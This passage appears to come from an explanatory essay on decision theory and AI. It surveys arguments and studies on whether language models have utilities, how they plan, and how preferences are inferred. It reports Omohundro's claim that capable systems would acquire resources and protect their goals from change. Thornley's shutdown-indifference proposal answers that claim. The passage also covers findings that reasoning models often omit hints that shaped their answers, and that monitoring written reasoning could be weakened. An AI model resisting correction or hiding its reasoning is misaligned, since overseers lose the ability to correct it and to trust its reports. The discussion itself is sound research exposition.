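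The argument so far supports using a different version of the theory for each job. Bermúdez thinks this is impossible because the jobs depend on one another. He argues that we ought to bring our beliefs and values into line with the axioms only because we deliberate with those beliefs and values. If a theory couldn't guide deliberation, then, we would have no grounds for judging deliberation by it. He argues similarly that guidance and explanation are linked, and concludes that decision theory can't do any of the three jobs.

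Buchak finds the first half of this mostly convincing but thinks it undermines the second. Bermúdez allows a critic to judge how a person set up her problem, including whether she overlooked an option. He also holds that the person can't use the theory to deliberate about how to set up the problem. If both claims are true, the theory's authority as a standard for judging choices can't come entirely from its use in deliberation. Bermúdez also accepts that distinguishing outcomes by how the person understands them works for guiding choices but not for judging them. This should be impossible if the theory must succeed or fail at both jobs together.

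She sees two ways out, and finds it more compelling to accept that a theory can be a good standard for judging choices without being much use for making them. Bell and colleagues already make a similar division, since their analyst takes an axiom from the standard but chooses his questions to suit what Ms Jones can answer. Bermúdez still has a point about Ms Jones's case, because the axiom helps her only if she accepts it as a reason to choose one treatment over the other.

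The other option is to keep the link between judging and guiding, and judge people only on what they do with the facts available to them. A man who never noticed the saucer could then be rational in breaking the sixth egg into the bowl. We could still criticise him for not noticing it, but Buchak suggests that this might be different from calling him irrational in the decision theorist's sense.

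## How far can these models be used for AI systems?

Engineers can write a program that calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the highest, but most of the AI systems people now use were not built that way. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it first to predict text and then to produce answers that score well with human or automatic raters. No one writes a utility function or a rule for choosing into it, so how it chooses is as open a question as how a person does. Researchers do have two advantages over psychologists, since they can put a question to the same model thousands of times and can record or alter what happens inside it.

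### Must a capable system maximise expected utility?

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would come to behave like expected-utility maximisers, however they started out. His argument starts from the money pump. A system with circular preferences wastes time, energy or money, and if it can inspect and rewrite its own program, it will notice the waste and fix the cause. Omohundro added that such a system would usually try to acquire resources and to protect its utility function from change, because both help with almost any goal. If he is right, we can predict these behaviours in future systems without knowing how anyone will build them.

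Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. Take any fixed rule for acting, and let h be a complete history of what a system observes and does. Now define a utility function over histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the rule prescribes, and 0 otherwise

A system that follows the rule is certain to get a utility of 1, and no other behaviour can do better. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. It maximises expected utility if the histories in which it always twitches have utility 1 and all others have 0, but it has no tendency to gather resources or protect itself.

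The same trick works for the car buyer who paid $150 to end up with the car she already had. Her preferences among cars are circular, but a theorist can give the highest utility to the history in which she makes exactly those three trades. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make a similar point about a system that picks its actions at random. A theorist may be able to assign it beliefs and a utility function too. (One that makes every outcome equally good would do.)

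Omohundro's conclusion is therefore informative only if we restrict what the utility function can be about, for instance to money or to the state of the world when the system has finished. Developers may impose such a restriction on some systems by rewarding them for results, but that is a claim about training, which no theorem about preferences can establish.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to a different step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People who share Omohundro's view often cite theorems as proof that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a plan that is worse than another available plan. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, and found that none of them proves this. They show that preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented in a particular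 way, but not that anything bad happens to an agent whose preferences violate the axioms.

Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but Thornley thinks they fail to show that preferences must be complete. Suppose an AI assistant has no preference between booking a week in Paris and a week in Rome. A €50 discount on either trip doesn't create a preference, so the assistant doesn't consider the two equally good. It could then swap discounted Paris for Rome, and later swap Rome for full-price Paris, losing €50 without having had a preference against either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that the assistant never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up discounted Paris, it can keep Rome but can't take Paris at full price. The rule prevents such losses while leaving the assistant's preferences incomplete.

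The assistant now acts as though it ranked Rome above full-price Paris, but only because of its earlier choice. On another day it might have kept the discounted trip to Paris. This matters in practice because Thornley has also proposed training AI systems to lack preferences between being shut down sooner and later, so that they would have no reason to resist. That proposal could not work if every capable system were bound to complete its preferences.

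Adam Bales, another philosopher, examined the argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023). He concluded that the argument fails, and that even if a system avoids exploitation, we can't infer that it will act as if maximising expected utility. One reason to doubt the argument is that removing a system's vulnerability to exploitation might use more resources than it saves, as with the car buyer's rule of thumb.

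A weaker version of Omohundro's claim is still plausible. If training or competition regularly penalizes a particular inconsistency, that inconsistency should become rarer. We therefore need to measure how consistent existing systems are.

### Do language models have utilities?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure it with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes, A and B, asked which it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only with a letter. They asked repeatedly and in both orders, because the answers varied. They then looked for a utility scale that would predict how often the model chose each outcome. In their formula, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

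probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose x half the time.

Such a scale fitted the answers of more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues also drew sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1%. For more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

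The result about lotteries matters most here, because a lack of cycles shows only that the answers come from some stable ranking. The car buyer who always took the *less* reliable car had a stable ranking too. Expected utility also requires the value of a lottery to equal the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that models come close to meeting this requirement but don't fully meet it.

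Their most widely discussed result concerns the value of human lives. They fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life equals ten American ones when b is higher for Japan by a × ln(10), or about 2.3a. When a is small, meaning that the number of lives has little effect on the answers, even a slight difference in b between countries produces an enormous exchange rate. The ten-to-one figure may therefore reflect insensitivity to numbers as much as any strong view about Americans.

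#### What happens if the model can decline to choose?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had created the preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

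This doesn't quite show that GPT-4o values the lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright, and its developers may have trained it to do so. But a model forced to choose between equally good options still has to pick one, and something other than a preference may decide which. Varying the number of lives should distinguish the two explanations, because a model that was only breaking ties would switch as soon as the other option saved one more life. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the numbers, which counts in their favour, but their exchange rates come from the fitted curves and so have the same problem with a.

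Small changes of wording and layout are a problem for both sides. Khan and colleagues gave five models questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of a phrase. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked models whether someone facing a moral dilemma should, or should not, take a certain action. Small models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the question was affirmative and up to 100% of the time when it contained a negation. Commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement among them fell from 73% to 59% under a simple negation. Human coders confirmed the instability, although counting only "agree" and "disagree" had exaggerated it.

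Wording can also create an apparent difference between models. Earlier researchers had reported that an OpenAI reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o did. In the standard trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. According to *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), the difference on that problem disappeared with a different prompt, and GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99–100% of the time.

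Mazeika and colleagues average over some variations in the prompt, such as the order of the options. This is reasonable if the variations are noise around a stable preference, but less so if each wording produces its own stable answer, because the average may then not match how the model answers in any situation where people use it.

#### Choosing a task and then doing it

More recent tests have mostly confirmed the finding about cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that cycles were rare in every model tested, including Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. But the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option doesn't change the relative appeal of the first two. (This is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns mixing lotteries.) The dinner guest who took the medium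 apple only when there was a large one also violated this condition, with good reason. A violation shows that no fixed scale for the options fits the choices, but it doesn't show why.

In most of these experiments, researchers only ask models what they would prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. The models favoured short tasks more strongly when the work was tedious, like alphabetising words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most liked a set of questions that the researchers had built from what the models wrote when told to write anything they wanted. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models.

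Several models also had a strong tendency to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Wang and colleagues removed this statistically, by adding a term α for position:

log-odds of choosing the first option = score of first − score of second + α

If α is 1, a model will choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 73% of the time. The published preferences are the scores that remain after subtracting this order effect. These scores may summarise well what each task contributes to the choice, but a system whose choices depend on the order of the options is not simply maximising utility over tasks.

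Wang and colleagues compare their method to experiments that pay people according to their choices, which gives them a reason to choose what they really prefer. The comparison assumes that doing a task can be better or worse for the model, which nobody has established. A model's preference for questions that resemble its own free writing might also arise because answers to those questions are the easiest for it to produce.

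### Do the utilities affect anything else?

If a model's utilities are like a person's desires, they should affect more than which of two options it picks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing what was at stake.

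| What the researchers varied | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, compared with low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best, compared with not | 76.8% |
| Calling it "world-class", compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others rule out some simple explanations for this result. The models could write better, the judges could tell when they did, and the models did not ignore the stated consequences, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

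The models' effort stayed the same when the value of the outcome changed, as measured by their own rankings. In this respect they resembled Adams's overtrained rats. Perhaps the models treated the sponsor as fictional, or perhaps writing an essay engages a different process from choosing between two letters. Either way, a utility function that predicted 94% of a model's answers to one kind of question did not predict how well the model would write.

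Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, looked at decisions in which probabilities matter. Four models read descriptions of patients and could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, each model stated the probability that the patient was ill. Call this p, and let c₁ be the cost of diagnosing a healthy patient as ill and c₂ the cost of missing an illness. Leaving aside the option to defer, an expected-utility maximiser diagnoses the illness when:

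p × c₂ > (1 − p) × c₁

If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 20%. The researchers inferred from each model's decisions how heavily it weighted the two errors. They needed its stated probabilities too, because the same decision fits different weights under different beliefs. A model that diagnoses an illness at a probability of 30% must weight a miss more than 2.3 times as heavily as a false alarm, but at 60% the ratio could be as low as 0.67. The researchers also asked each model what weights it was using.

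| Model | Decisions that fit its stated costs | Decisions that fit the inferred costs | The same, when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

Yamin and colleagues chose the inferred costs to fit the decisions, which gives those costs an advantage, but the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is too large to dismiss for that reason. The last column is more interesting. An expected-utility maximiser that was already using its own probability would learn nothing from seeing it in the prompt. When these models saw it, they became more consistent and deferred less, and the costs inferred from their decisions changed. This suggests that without the reminder they were not combining a stable probability with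 a stable set of costs, even though a formula that assumes they were doing so fits most of their decisions.

Yamin and colleagues note that their method can describe only observable behaviour, not the mechanisms behind it, but they still found it useful. When they told models which costs to use, the costs the method inferred usually moved in the right direction, and the size of the shift predicted much of the improvement in the decisions.

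### What can be learned about the inside?

An agent's behaviour can reveal something about its internal workings if the agent is good at enough different things. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must contain a model of its world, meaning a set of probabilities for what will follow each action in each situation. They don't assume that the agent obeys Savage's axioms, only that it doesn't succeed too much less often than the best possible agent would.

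The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose a warehouse robot's gripper picks up a certain kind of box 70% of the time, but we don't know this. We ask the robot to make ten attempts and aim for either at most k successes or more than k. Before starting, it must turn left if it is aiming for at most k and right if it is aiming for more.

| Goals on offer | Chance of the first | Chance of the second | A competent robot turns |
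|---|---|---|---|
| At most 6 successes, or more than 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| At most 7 successes, or more than 7 | 62% | 38% | left |

The robot switches between 6 and 7, so we can infer that the gripper works about seven times in ten. We can recover the whole model from the robot's behaviour by repeating this for every action and situation.

More competent agents must carry more accurate models. For an event with true probability P, the error is at most:

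√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In this bound, n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall below the best possible. If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0) at goals with 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5) must handle 101 sub-goals to get the same guarantee. Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need a model.

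Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models of a small simulated world, with 20 situations and five actions, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Their theorem covers only worlds that the agent can observe fully, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent can observe only partly.

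The result is stronger than a representation theorem in one way. Savage's theorem derives beliefs that fit an agent's choices, but these may have nothing to do with the real world. The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover are close to the true ones. However, they note that they proved only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Someone could recover a lot about the moon's orbit from a long enough table of tides, although the table doesn't calculate anything. Similarly, an agent might have stored the right first move for a huge number of goals. The theorem establishes what information the agent must contain, but not how the agent represents and uses it, which is Marr's second level.

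*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) argues that a program can act with intent even if it only looks up a stored response and never plans. The paper relies on a legal account in which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't require planning, and people's habitual actions can be intentional too. The argument is weakest on belief, because a stored value combines how likely a result is with how good it is, so it is hard to say what the program believes the action will bring about.

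#### Looking for plans

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a network. Thomas Bush and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with a network that had learned to play Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a planner or a model of the game.

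Bush and colleagues trained simple detectors to read, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the player would later step onto each square of the board and the direction in which a box would later leave it. The detectors worked, which meant that the network represented future moves. The researchers then watched these representations develop while the network processed a position. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered the activity to insert a different route, the player tended to follow it.

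The last step makes the evidence convincing, because a detector might pick up information that the network never uses. Hayden and Niv raised the same worry about neurons that correlate with value. Here, changing the representation changed the behaviour, so the network does use the information. The result also shows that "model-free" describes how engineers trained the network, not what it learned to do. It doesn't show that the network calculates expected utilities, since the network could search for a route to the targets without weighing probabilities.

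*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, found planning on a smaller scale in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model began writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, it activated candidate words for the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

#### Can we trust what a model writes about its reasoning?

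The same researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the size of the sum. Another used the 6 and the 9 to compute its last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and learned separately how to add, so its explanation was not evidence of how it had got the answer.

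That explanation came after the event, whereas reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the answer can depend on it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of text in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

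These questions were easy enough that a model could use the hint without writing anything about it. On a long problem, it may have to write down intermediate results because it can't hold them all internally. For that reason, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's written reasoning is a valuable way to catch misbehaviour. They also warned that further training could make this reasoning less revealing, for example if developers reward models for reasoning that looks good.

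In late 2026, a model's written reasoning counts as evidence in much the same way that thinking aloud does in psychology. It can suggest what to investigate, and it is more trustworthy when the task could hardly be done without it. Writing out the reasoning can also change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. When Khan and colleagues asked models to give reasons before rating job applications, some ratings shifted considerably. To find out whether a written step mattered, a researcher has to change the step and see whether the answer changes too, as Bush and colleagues did with the routes.

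### Can an AI learn what people want from their choices?

Developers also use choice models to teach AI systems what people want. In a common method, people compare two answers and say which is better, and a program infers a scale of value from the comparisons. This treats people's choices as evidence of their preferences, so it requires some assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how much depends on that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. A person who always maximises R behaves exactly like one who always minimises the negative of R.

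On the first account, for example, chooser A values money by its square root and takes the option it likes most, while on the second, A dislikes money by the same amount and takes the option it likes least.

| | Maximiser of R | Minimiser of −R |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for sure | 6.32 | −6.32 |
| 80% chance of $100 | 8 | −8 |
| Rule | take the highest | take the lowest |
| Choice | gamble | gamble |

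In one account, A values money and picks the option with the highest value. In the second, every value is multiplied by −1 and A picks the lowest. The two changes cancel out, so the accounts agree about every choice A could face. But the second account gives money a negative value, so an assistant that believed it and wanted to give A what A values would take A's money away.

The second account is only a minus sign or two longer than the first, so a preference for simple explanations would not rule it out. In a third account, A wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an accurate account of a human, with the biases and shortcuts that separate what we want from what we do, would be far more complicated than any of these. A program that looked for the simplest explanation would therefore tend to miss the right one.

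More data about people's choices won't help a program work out what they want. Richens and colleagues note that a program can fully determine what an agent wants only by observing it in several environments, and even that assumes the agent acts optimally. Without that assumption, the program can't distinguish an agent that maximises a goal from one that minimises the opposite goal, because both make the same choices in every environment. An assumption that doesn't come from choices would help, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, or that someone who expresses regret has probably made a mistake. We constantly make such assumptions about each other, and most of them are probably true, but a behaviourist who refuses to go beyond choices can't justify any of them.

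Comparisons can also mislead when people have no settled preference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who judges a decision rule by several priorities, each of which matters to her in its own right. When two strong priorities conflict, forcing her to choose can distort her answers. Under this model, letting people say they are undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. Khan and colleagues' neutral option similarly let GPT-4o avoid a forced choice, and in both cases the forced format had imposed completeness on the chooser.

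#### Copying the steps

Another approach is to build the way people decide into the program. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, people had described using simple rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and some counted how many features favoured each patient. One participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human".

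The program by Cousins and colleagues assumes two stages. It first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and then adds up the edited scores and compares the totals. It learns the editing rules from each person's choices. They tested it on 55 real participants in two studies and on simulated participants whose rules they knew.

| Model | Study 1 | Study 2 | Simulated people |
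|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the raw features) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices no better, or barely better, than a weighted sum. Its advantage is that people can read what it has learned. For one participant, it found that having any dependents mattered a great deal, having two instead of one mattered little, and the years of life a transplant would add counted only if the patient had no dependents. A weighted sum can't express any of this, and Centaur doesn't offer a readable rule.

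For the simulated people, the program recovered thresholds that the researchers had built in, so we know it can find such rules when they exist. For the real participants, the rules could be checked only against more choices. The model also excludes a process that people do use, which is counting which patient is better on more features. This process can produce circular preferences, as it did for the car buyer. Because the model gives each patient a total score, the preferences it predicts can never be circular, so it would have to approximate these choices with a consistent ranking.

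Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains. The program assumes that participants give the kidney to the patient they think should have it, and no pattern in their choices could confirm this. But a participant can read a rule about dependents, unlike the weights inside a large network. She can then say that she didn't decide that way, or that she did but now thinks the rule is unfair.
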